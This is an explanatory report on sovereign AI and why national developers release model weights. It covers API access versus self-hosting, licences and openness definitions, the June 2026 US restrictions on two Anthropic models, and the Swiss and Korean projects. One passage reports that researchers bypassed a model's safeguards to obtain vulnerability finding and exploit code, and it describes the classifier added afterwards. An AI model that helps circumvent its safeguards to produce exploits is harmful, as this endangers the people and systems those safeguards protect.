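# Why National AI Developers Release Model Weights, and What Industry and Outside Reviewers Gain

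## Open weights, APIs and sovereign AI: the basic terms

Sovereign AI is government-backed work to give a country its own computing capacity, AI models or data, so that it depends less on foreign suppliers. The United States and China hold 90 per cent of the computing power needed for the most advanced AI, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a survey by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Companies from those two countries have also built nearly all of the top-ranked models. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, governments elsewhere have responded by funding data centres, national collections of text and their own models.

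By January 2026, 43 of the 50 model projects had released their model's weights or announced that they would, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by a co-author of the CNAS survey. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. A government could instead keep the weights private and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models. Supporters of publishing argue that it gives a country lasting control over the technology and helps domestic firms. They also expect outside inspection to make people more willing to trust and use the model. The main objection is that nobody can withdraw weights once others have copied them.

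### One request, handled two ways

A.X K1, a Korean model that the telephone company SK Telecom announced in December 2025, has 519 billion weights, also called parameters. To answer a question, a computer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those numbers through 61 layers of arithmetic that combine them with the weights. The result is a score for each of the 160,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. The computer picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It uses only about 33 billion of the parameters for any one token, but it has to keep all of them in memory. At one byte each, they fill about 519 gigabytes, so holding them takes at least four of Nvidia's H200 chips.

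Suppose a tax office wants to summarise a taxpayer's letter with a model that is available both through an API and as downloadable weights. An API is an interface through which customers send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers, so the office would have to send the letter to the provider. If the office downloads the weights instead, it can run the model itself, which is known as self-hosting. The computation is the same either way, so the summary is equally good if the settings are the same.

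Through the API, the office's program sends the letter over the internet to the provider. The letter is encrypted on the way, but the provider's computers need the readable text to run the model on it. What happens to the text afterwards depends on the provider's rules. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days and does not train on them unless the customer opts in. Customers that OpenAI approves for Zero Data Retention are exempt, and it keeps neither their prompts nor their responses after processing. OpenAI offers local storage in ten regions but local processing in only three: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. An Indian or South Korean office's data may therefore be stored at home but processed abroad.

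The provider also decides which models customers can use. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act sooner. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5, which shuts down on 11 December 2026, but only three for GPT-4.1, which shuts down in January. If the tax office had paid to adapt one of these models to its own forms, the adapted version would become unavailable on the same day as the original. A government order can also limit the provider's choice. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of its models for every customer after a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

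Self-hosting changes little for the person who writes the office's software. With vLLM, a program for running models, one command loads the weights and starts a server that takes requests in the same format as OpenAI's. The example in vLLM's documentation uses OpenAI's own client software, with the address changed to the user's own machine. With this setup, the letter stays inside the office's network. The model can also run without any outside connection. ThaiSC's *วิธีการ download จาก Hugging face*, a guide for users of Thailand's LANTA supercomputer, explains how to download a model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and then run it offline.

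The weights on the office's disk stay the same until the office changes them. It can train them further on its own documents, or keep an old version for ten years because its staff know that version's faults. The developer cannot alter the model or turn it off. In exchange, the office takes on work the provider would otherwise do, such as buying hardware and watching for misuse. If the office rents its computers from a cloud company, that company can still shut off the machines, though it has no such control over the model.

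### Degrees of release

API access and free download are two points on a longer scale of openness. The table lists types of release from least to most open. The third column gives the matching label from a vocabulary that the G7 (2026) digital ministers agreed in Paris in May because, they noted, the meaning of "open-weight" and "open source" AI is still in dispute.

| Degree of release | What the user gets | G7 label | Example |
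|---|---|---|---|
| API only | Answers from a model on the provider's computers | None | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Weights licensed privately | A copy for one customer, under contract | None | Reportedly, the model beneath Kazakhstan's AlemLLM |
| Weights published with restrictions | A free download, with limits on use | Weights Available AI | Meta's Llama 2 |
| Weights under a permissive licence | A free download, with commercial use, changes and redistribution allowed | Open Weights AI | SK Telecom's A.X K1 |
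| Fully open model | The weights, the training code, and the training data or the means to rebuild it | Open Source AI, with or without Open Data | OLMo, from the US research institute AI2 |

There is little public information about private licences. Among national projects, the closest example is AlemLLM. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) says Kazakhstan built it with technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on a proprietary Chinese model. A customer with a private copy can run the model offline, but a contract that outsiders normally never see determines what else the customer may do with it.

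An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, whatever the licence says about their use and whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. This definition covers the last three rows of the table. The G7 ministers, however, use "open weights" only for models under an open-source licence. Permissive licences, such as the Apache 2.0 licence that A.X K1 carries, set few conditions. Restrictive licences may rule out commercial use, certain countries or certain purposes, but they bind only people who respect them or whom the developer can take to court. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models although Meta's licence forbade it.

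Many developers call open-weight models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that approves open-source software licences, objects to this. Its definition of open-source AI, announced on 28 October 2024, requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The developer must therefore release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

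Everything short of a fully open model fails this test. API-only and privately licensed models fail because the public has nothing to study or share. Restricted weights fail because their terms limit what people can use the system for. Even a model like A.X K1, whose licence allows nearly everything, fails if judged on its weights alone, because the licence does not supply the training code or information about the training data. A developer cannot avoid this by claiming that only the weights are open source, since the definition applies in the same way to weights on their own.

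According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers tested the definition on existing models, and OLMo and four others passed. Llama 2 failed, and so did Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. Falcon, from an Abu Dhabi government institute, would probably have passed if its licence terms had been different.

Some critics find the definition too weak. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argues that training data is a neural network's source code, and that a definition that lets developers keep it secret makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that developers do not normally modify a trained model by going back to its data, and that hospitals, for example, could never release an open-source model if they had to publish patient records with it. A description of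 the data may be enough for adapting a model, but it is a poor substitute for the data itself when someone wants to search for a particular person or book. The G7 ministers avoided the dispute by putting models with full public data in a separate tier.

Full openness is rare under any of these definitions. More than half of the foundation models on the market in 2025 were open-weight, according to the OECD's *AI openness*. But of 95 notable models released that year, only four were fully open source and 80 came without training code, according to Fudan University, citing Stanford's AI Index. These figures cover different sets of models, so they can't be combined into one percentage. Still, they suggest that developers are more willing to release weights than other parts of a model.

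### Base models and training from scratch

The weights of a model trained from scratch begin as random numbers. The developer's computers work through a large body of text, guess each next token, and adjust the weights slightly after every wrong guess. For A.X K1, this stage used about 10 trillion tokens and took 73 days on more than a thousand H200 chips, not counting the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

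Most countries cannot afford to train a model from scratch, or would rather not. They take an existing model, the base model, and train it further. Fine-tuning trains it on a fairly small set of new material, such as questions and answers in the national language or a ministry's past decisions. If the base model is very weak in that language, the developer may first train it on a large quantity of raw text, a step called continued pretraining, and then fine-tune it. Either way, the result is a new set of weights, which the developer can publish if the base model's licence permits.

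A model trained from scratch can become the base for an adapted one. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the Canton of Ticino then adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the canton's model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models, even though Apertus itself is well behind the world's best. Trailing the best models is typical of national models trained from scratch. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

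### What counts as sovereign AI

The fullest count of these efforts is CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index*, launched in April 2026, which sets three conditions for including a project. A government must have contributed something material, such as money, land or computing time, and a document such as a contract or a published strategy must show its role. The project must aim to treat domestic AI as a strategic asset, for security, for the economy, or for language and culture. It must also produce or adapt a substantial model, dataset or piece of infrastructure. Where the budget is public, the minimum government contribution is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data. Where it is not, CNAS's researchers judge the scale from evidence such as the model's size. The index includes only projects that a government announced or started after 1 December 2022.

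CNAS excludes the United States and China, whose companies supply much of what everyone else uses. It also excludes private projects without government backing, regulation without investment, and contracts that mainly buy access to a commercial API. So a government that gives its whole civil service AI tools through a foreign API is not counted, while one that fine-tunes a small model for $250,000 may be.

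In June 2026 the index held 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. Infrastructure made up 59 per cent of them, models 32 per cent and data 9 per cent. Of the roughly 63 model projects, 25 name the base model they used, most often Meta's Llama, and 21 are from-scratch efforts, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. These figures should be treated as approximate because they do not quite agree. A 32 per cent share of 184 projects is 59, not 63, and CNAS elsewhere puts the from-scratch share of model projects at 40 per cent, not a third. The index also includes projects that have a formal commitment but have not yet been built, and CNAS warns that some announced projects may never materialise.

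CNAS itself calls a consensus on the definition "elusive". In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) define AI sovereignty as a range of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions about AI, and they consider complete self-sufficiency out of reach for almost any country. Their definition describes a goal, which a country may approach by choosing its suppliers well, whereas CNAS counts projects. Ukraine takes a more practical view. It built its national model on Google's open-weight Gemma because, according to a Ukrainian contribution to a Tony Blair Institute report, "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer". On that view, who trained the base model matters little, as long as Ukraine holds a copy and can change it.

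### Who the national developers are

"National developer" covers both public research bodies and state-backed companies. ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal university, built Apertus with its sister university EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, and none of the three depends on selling the model. State-backed companies include G42 in Abu Dhabi, whose shareholders include the state investment fund Mubadala. In September 2025 G42 and a local university released K2-Think, which they had built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

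SK Telecom, a private firm, led the consortium behind A.X K1 and obtained the chips itself, while South Korea's science ministry supported the work with grants of undisclosed size. Through its programme, the ministry seeks models that Korean developers train from scratch and that other businesses can use commercially. SK Telecom also has shareholders and competitors to consider, so publishing the weights may put it at a disadvantage that ETH Zurich would not face.

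## What control a country gains by holding a model's weights

Most governments with a model project do not insist on training everything themselves. CNAS found that they mostly think of sovereignty over a model as being able to run, modify and govern it at home, without depending on a foreign company's API or licence terms. Open weights seem to offer exactly that. The argument has four steps:

1. A provider, or the provider's government, can end a country's access to a model through an API.
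2. Weights that the country has downloaded keep working, whatever the provider or its government decides.
3. Whoever holds the weights can modify the model and host it under local law.
4. So holding weights gives a country control that an API does not.

Some evidence for the first step comes from digital services other than AI. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, gives two examples. In October 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an executive order by President Trump. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under US sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services. In June 2026 the US government also restricted two companies' newest AI models within two weeks.

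### The restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. That Friday, an export control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Legally this was a licence requirement, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, so Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission to serve foreign nationals.

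The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so Americans lost access to the two models as well. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says it then gave the same tasks to less capable models, and that several of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, while every model it tested could produce the exploit. Anthropic had a lot at stake, so its account may be incomplete. Regardless of who was right, customers in cities such as Lyon and Seoul lost access to the model and had no part in the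 dispute.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, almost 19 days after the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

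The service also came back slightly changed, and foreign customers had no say in the changes. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding work. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model.

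OpenAI's case was milder. It briefed the government on its GPT-5.6 models before launch and, at the government's request, began on 26 June with a preview for about 20 vetted partners (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*). All the partners were based in the United States, and OpenAI had given the government their names. Dunya News' *OpenAI launches limited release of new model in US only* (2026) reports that the partners' overseas employees could also use the models. Access therefore depended on the customer's location, whereas under the order to Anthropic it depended on the user's nationality. The Commerce Department then cleared a wide release, which OpenAI scheduled for 9 July. OpenAI had cooperated but said the process should not become "the long-term default" (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*).

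Other governments reacted to the Anthropic order within days. The European Commission said measures against the risks of advanced AI should not discriminate against partners. On 15 June its executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, Henna Virkkunen, said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). G7 leaders met in Evian that week. President Macron called it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of advanced models, but described its reaction as "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He asked the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. He also looked for a way for "trusted partners" to use the American models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around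 Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

The phrase "kill switch", meaning the power to shut a service off remotely, kept recurring in Europe. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford FSI memo from a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment on 17 June, concludes that foreign reaction centred on this power rather than on the dangerous abilities that had prompted the order.

The first step of the argument is therefore true, because a government did cut off foreign users of an API on the day it decided to. But the restrictions lasted less than three weeks and covered only the newest models, which open weights could not have replaced. At the end of June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), the best Chinese open-weight models rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had never had to withdraw. A country that had downloaded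 the best of them would have had roughly what it could still buy from Anthropic, and nothing as strong as Fable 5. Weights would matter far more if an allied country lost every American model at once, which has not happened.

### What could still stop a downloaded model

A country that holds a model's weights can keep them indefinitely, but it needs computers to run them, and most of those are American. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. More than three-fifths of all infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of the total, involve a US company. In CNAS's view, building a national data centre to avoid American cloud companies only shifts a country's dependence to another layer of American technology. CNAS does not expect any computing project outside China to be wholly independent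 of that technology in the near term.

This is a serious objection to claims of full independence, but it does less to weaken the argument for holding weights, because a country would feel the loss of chip supplies more slowly than the loss of access to a foreign company's model. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on the day of the order. If Washington blocked chip sales to a country, the chips already in its data centres would keep running, because they don't need a connection to Nvidia. The country would feel the loss when it wanted to expand or when machines wore out, and would have months or years to find another supplier or negotiate. In the meantime, its tax office could keep using the model. This assumes that the country or a domestic company owns the machines.

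Weights also become outdated. A model trained in 2025 has no information about a tax law passed in 2026, but the office can fix that fairly easily by including the text of the law in its request or fine-tuning the model on it. Falling behind newer models is harder to fix, and how much it matters depends on the job. Stanford FSI separates uses for which a less advanced model is "good enough" from those that need the best available. Summarising letters probably belongs in the first group, since a model that does it well today will do it equally well in five years. Finding flaws in a power company's software before attackers do is different, because how good the model must be depends on the attackers' tools. The French AI and Digital Council had this in mind when it named the loss of cybersecurity models such as Mythos as a serious vulnerability.

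A country that wants its weights to stay current has to train new models itself or hope that foreign developers keep publishing theirs, which governments may restrict. Stanford FSI expects many countries to secure access to foreign models while building some capacity at home in case that access fails. Under that plan, a downloaded model serves as a fallback.

The licence is a third way for someone else to keep some control over the model. Meta's Llama, the most common base model, underlies at least 14 of the national projects that CNAS tracks. If a user breaks the terms of Llama's licence, Meta may end it and require the user to delete the model. For Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta also withheld the licence from individuals living in the European Union and companies with their main place of business there. This restriction works in practice because a company that obeys the law will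 not build a service on a model it has no right to use, even though Meta has no technical means of removing a copy from the company's server. The Apache 2.0 licence avoids most of this problem because its copyright grant is perpetual and irrevocable. A country's control over its model therefore depends heavily on which base model it chooses.

### Hosting under local law, and who does the work

Self-hosting gives a country legal control mainly because no foreign company handles the data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data, even if it is stored abroad. Chatham House, the London policy institute, reports growing concern about this among American allies. A Canadian government white paper warned in November 2025 that the country's data sovereignty would be at risk if another jurisdiction claimed legal control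 over data stored in Canada and acted on the claim. If a Canadian ministry runs a model on its own servers, no American company has the data to hand over.

The same reasoning applies to Chinese models. Chatham House notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek faces bans from German app stores over data protection. The problem is the app, which sends users' text to DeepSeek's computers. A German hospital that runs DeepSeek's published weights on its own server sends DeepSeek nothing. However, the model still behaves as DeepSeek trained it to, and the hospital needs people who can retrain it to change that behavior.

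Hosting a model takes competent system administrators, and modifying one takes staff who can assemble training data, run the training and notice when the new version has got worse at something else. Those people are scarce. Stanford FSI finds that many sovereign AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. According to the French AI and Digital Council, even France has few frontier AI jobs outside rare exceptions such as Mistral and AMI Labs. The June order affected many foreign developers who work for American companies, and the council saw a chance for France to recruit them. The Canton of Ticino's adaptation of Apertus for translation suggests that a small government can put a model to its own use. But Switzerland also has ETH Zurich and EPFL, which had just trained Apertus, and most countries have no similar institutions nearby.

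If a country holds a model's weights under a secure licence, on machines it controls, nobody abroad can switch the model off at short notice. How much more the country can do with the model depends on its engineers.

### Possessing weights and publishing them

The four steps are about a country holding a copy of the weights, and none of them involves publishing them. A country can get a copy by private contract.

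The French company Mistral has released several models under Apache 2.0 for anyone to download. When it launched Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, it kept the weights private but offered to install the model on customers' own machines, with as few as four chips. If a French ministry bought such a copy and ran it on servers with no outside connection, a US order to American companies would not affect it, and Mistral could not switch it off. The ministry's data would stay under French law, and the ministry could train the model on its own documents if the contract allowed fine-tuning. It would have all the control expected from holding the weights, even though Mistral never published them.

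A private copy can give a country less control, depending on the contract. The licence may last three years, forbid fine-tuning, or stop the ministry from passing the model to a regional hospital. A vendor may also deliver the model inside software that stops working when a licence key expires, even though the customer still has the file. The argument for control holds only if the holder can run its copy without anyone else's permission. Outsiders cannot tell whether Kazakhstan's AlemLLM meets that standard.

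Publication removes this uncertainty for the user, because everyone gets the same file and can read the same licence. It also removes the need to negotiate for a private copy, as Ukraine would have had to do with Google if the Gemma weights had not already been published. This gives Ukraine a strong reason to want Google to publish, but no reason to publish the model it built on Gemma, which it would control just as fully if it kept the weights on a government server. The control argument explains why countries want other people's weights to be open, but it does little to explain why they release their own.

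Publishing the weights adds two benefits at home. The developer can supply every school, court and company in the country without a contract for each, and people who have downloaded the model keep it even if the developer fails, a foreign buyer takes it over, or a new government closes the programme. A government could get much of the second benefit without publication by requiring the developer to deposit a copy with the national library or a supercomputing centre.

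Publishing a model's weights can also mean giving up leverage for good. Stanford FSI describes countries looking for leverage, meaning something that others need and that they could withhold if cut off themselves, such as critical minerals or a large market. A very good model that foreigners could use only with its owner's consent would be leverage of this sort. Most national developers lose little by publishing, because few foreigners would miss a model that trails the leaders, but a country whose model came close to the leaders would lose more.

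So a national developer that publishes its weights needs reasons other than giving its own country control, such as helping domestic firms or allowing outside inspection.

### Two hard cases

Projects often mix foreign and domestic parts, so it helps to ask, for each one, who can stop the service at short notice and who can change the model.

| Arrangement | Who can stop it at short notice | Who can change the model |
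|---|---|---|
| Foreign company's API | The company or its government | The company |
| Foreign open-weight model on a US company's cloud inside the country | The cloud company or the US government, by shutting off the machines | The user, within the licence |
| Private copy on the country's own machines | Nobody abroad, unless the software needs a key | The user, if the contract allows it |
| Open-weight model on the country's own machines | Nobody abroad | The user, within the licence |
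| Home-trained model sold only by API | The domestic company or the country's own government | The domestic company |

Abu Dhabi's government has a cloud of the kind in the second row. CNAS lists the project at $3.54 billion, with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips inside the emirate. Oracle, an American company, operates it, and one stated aim is to keep sensitive government data from leaving the emirate. If a department there ran a Chinese open-weight model, it could fine-tune the model, and neither the Chinese developer nor Beijing could withdraw it. The data would physically stay in Abu Dhabi, but the CLOUD Act covers companies like Oracle, and Washington could also order Oracle to stop serving the department. The French AI and Digital Council similarly says that hosting on French soil may give France some leverage in negotiations but would not stop Washington from activating a kill switch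 on American services.

That still leaves the department better off than an API customer. The council itself thinks a large or lasting cut-off is unlikely for ordinary services such as cloud hosting, and the American restrictions of June fell on the newest AI models. Who operates the data centre matters more here than where it is. If a cut-off did happen, the department would lose the machines but keep the model, provided it had stored a copy of the weights, including its own fine-tuned version, outside Oracle's cloud. It could start again once it found other chips. Without a spare copy and somewhere to run it, the open weights would protect it very little.

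For the last row, suppose SK Telecom had kept A.X K1's weights private and sold access from data centres in South Korea. The US government could not have shut that service down with an order like the one it sent to Anthropic, because SK Telecom is a Korean company operating in South Korea. The South Korean government could regulate the company, and could have made continued service a condition of its grants. This would protect South Korea against foreign governments nearly as well as publishing the weights, and the country would have sovereign AI in most senses of the term.

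A hospital in Busan would see less difference between a Korean API and a foreign one. SK Telecom would receive its patients' text, set the price and decide when to retire the model, just as OpenAI does for its customers. If SK Telecom later sold its AI business abroad, both the hospital and the Korean state would be using a foreign API, unless someone had kept a copy of the model. By publishing A.X K1 under Apache 2.0, SK Telecom gave the hospital control over the model that the company would otherwise have kept. It gave the same control to a hospital in Hanoi, for which a Korean API would also have been a foreign service that someone else could switch off.

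## What national developers have released and on what terms

Most governments that pay for a language model also release its weights. Consensus Drift counted 50 projects outside the United States and China in January 2026. Of these, 26 had released weights under permissive licences and 11 had released them with restrictions. Six had announced open weights but not yet released them, three were closed, and four could not be classified because there was too little public information.

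Only 37 of the 50 had published anything by then. The terms of the 11 restricted releases vary, with some licences only requiring users to credit the developer, which a company can do in a line of text, and others forbidding commercial use.

Outside developers, rather than governments, set some of these terms. Of the 40 projects that disclosed how they built their models, 17 trained from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model, and four did both. Developers who adapt a model generally pass on its licence. If a ministry's model carries Llama's conditions, for example, Meta wrote them and the ministry decided only whether to publish. The from-scratch projects are better evidence of what governments want because no outside licence binds them. Most of them also publish their models, including Italy's Minerva, Germany's SOOFI and India's BharatGen.

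CNAS relies on public documents, so its index probably misses some closed projects, such as any model that a defence ministry built in secret.

The count also doesn't measure how good the models are or whether people use them. A project that put a small, weak model on Hugging Face two years ago adds as much to the total as SK Telecom's A.X K1. Because the count covers only weights, it doesn't distinguish developers that published their training data from those that kept it private.

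### Switzerland: Apertus

Apertus is one of the most complete releases by any national developer. It comes from the Swiss AI Initiative, which ETH Zurich and EPFL started in December 2023 with more than 10 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one hour's work by one AI chip), according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. The initiative uses Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. The ETH Board, which supervises the two universities, allocated 20 million Swiss francs to the initiative for 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. Industry partners and donors also contribute. These sums cover the whole initiative, so Apertus alone cost less.

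The first version of Apertus appeared in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) also published the training code, copies of the model saved during training, the tests they ran and the scripts that prepare the training data. A laboratory with enough chips could use these materials to repeat the training. The training text contains 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of it is not in English.

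Because the team published how it assembled its data, it had to be able to defend what was in it. Many websites have a robots.txt file that lists the pages automated crawlers should leave alone. The team applied the sites' preferences as of January 2025 to older collections of web text as well. If a newspaper had blocked AI crawlers by that date, the team also removed its articles from 2019. The team filtered out personal information and toxic text too, and designed these choices to meet the data rules in the EU's AI Act.

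Apertus also uses the Goldfish objective, a training method that makes it less likely to reproduce its training text. Models normally learn from every token in a passage, but this method skips some, so the model never learns the full wording and departs from it if it starts to repeat the passage. In the team's tests, this strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of text the model had seen 128 times.

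These rules reduced the model's performance. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, told Swissinfo that truly open-source developers are unlikely to use some data, and that "this has consequences on performance". An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports both remarks. Nobody has measured how much of that gap comes from the data rules and how much from having less computing power, but a laboratory this small would probably have trailed even without those rules.

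The developers cite trust and reuse as their reasons for openness. Martin Jaggi of EPFL said at the launch that the team wanted to provide "a blueprint" for a trustworthy, sovereign and inclusive model, according to Swisscom (2025), a telecoms company and the initiative's strategic partner. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich says Apertus is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models.

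Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The team continued training the two existing models, adding 4 trillion tokens for the smaller one and 2 trillion for the larger. The new models accept images and sound as well as text. The team has also made 16 compact models for weaker hardware, and it plans Apertus 2.0 for 2027.

The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* is still licensed under Apache 2.0, but to download it from Hugging Face, users must log in, share their email address and username with the developers, and accept a usage policy that is not part of Apache 2.0. A strict reader of the Open Source Initiative's definition might object to these extra terms, although far more of Apertus is public than of most models that nobody would challenge on this point.

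On the same page, the Swiss developers ask users to download new weights every six months. People can ask the developers to delete their personal data, and the developers respond by changing their data filters and publishing updated weights at least twice a year. A company with an API could replace the model for all its customers at once, but the Swiss team can't replace copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone who keeps the September 2025 weights also keeps any information the model retained about the people who made those requests.

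### South Korea: an open competition

South Korea's science ministry launched its Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project as a contest in June 2025. According to CNAS, the project's design includes open-source release for commercial use. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the original target was at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models.

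The ministry chose five teams and has since made two rounds of cuts. In January 2026 it eliminated the teams led by Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest search company, and NC AI, part of a games company. It then replaced one of them with Motif Technologies, a start-up with about 30 developers. The second evaluation, in August, compared four new models, including SK Telecom's A.X K2, the successor to A.X K1.

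| Team | Model | Score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Result in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world, ahead of every other model from outside the United States and China, on the index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. It lost because the ministry also counted expert reviews and user evaluations, which made up 35 and 25 of the 100 points, while benchmarks made up 40. The gaps were small in every category, and a different team came first in each. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) quotes the vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, as saying that Motif had outstanding technology but scored somewhat lower on usability and applicability.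 SK Telecom got credit for large commercial deployments, and Upstage for putting its model into the web portal Daum.

Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). In October, the three other teams were still the only ones in the contest. The ministry's choice is defensible, since a model that wins tests but that few firms adopt would do little for industry. But the ministry did not publish the teams' individual scores, so outsiders cannot check how it weighed test results against adoption.

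Open release softens the effect of eliminating a team like Motif. Motif said in July that it would publish the final version of Motif 3 as open source, according to the Korean news report *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입* (서, 2026). It had used about 700 government-supplied GPUs to build the model. Once such a model is public, a Korean software company can keep using it even though the ministry will not fund its successor. If the teams had kept their weights private, each elimination would have risked wasting the publicly funded part of the work.

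The support for the remaining teams is mostly computing time. The ministry raised it from about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second half. At the August briefing, a ministry official valued this at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, the cost of renting the chips for six months (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*).

A.X K1, SK Telecom's 519-billion-parameter model from 2025, was funded differently. The company bought its own chips, and the state contributed grants and help with data. SK Telecom's partners included the games company Krafton, the chip designer Rebellions and two leading universities. According to its technical report, the aim was to reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models. SK Telecom released the weights under the Apache license, but described the training data only in general terms, as a mixture of web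 pages, code, books, Korean PDF documents and synthetic text. Anyone can build a product on A.X K1, but outsiders don't have enough information to rebuild it, as they can with the Swiss materials.

By autumn the ministry had begun to doubt its plan, because American models had improved along with the Korean ones. Officials pointed in particular to the arrival of Claude Mythos. On 5 October the government announced a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). It will spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data, and companies must match the state's money, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). The ministry planned to invite applications in December, once the National Assembly had passed the budget, and to choose the recipients around February 2027, according to *정부, 4.7조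 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026, ZDNet Korea).

The original contest continues, and the ministry will pick two finalists in February 2027 and support them through a fourth round. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, now says the aim is to bring these models closer to the open-weight models that people use worldwide, a lower bar than 95 per cent of the best. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds, and wonders whether the older project would then have a purpose. Bae answers that industry also needs cheaper models for particular fields.

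The new programme may also change the terms of release. The state gave the earlier teams grants and chips, but it will invest in the new programme by taking shares. Shareholders gain when the company earns money, and a company usually earns more from a model that customers can't get free elsewhere. The government has named the leading Chinese open-source models as the new programme's competition, which indicates how good the models should be but not whether Korea will publish them.

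### Abu Dhabi: Falcon's changing licences

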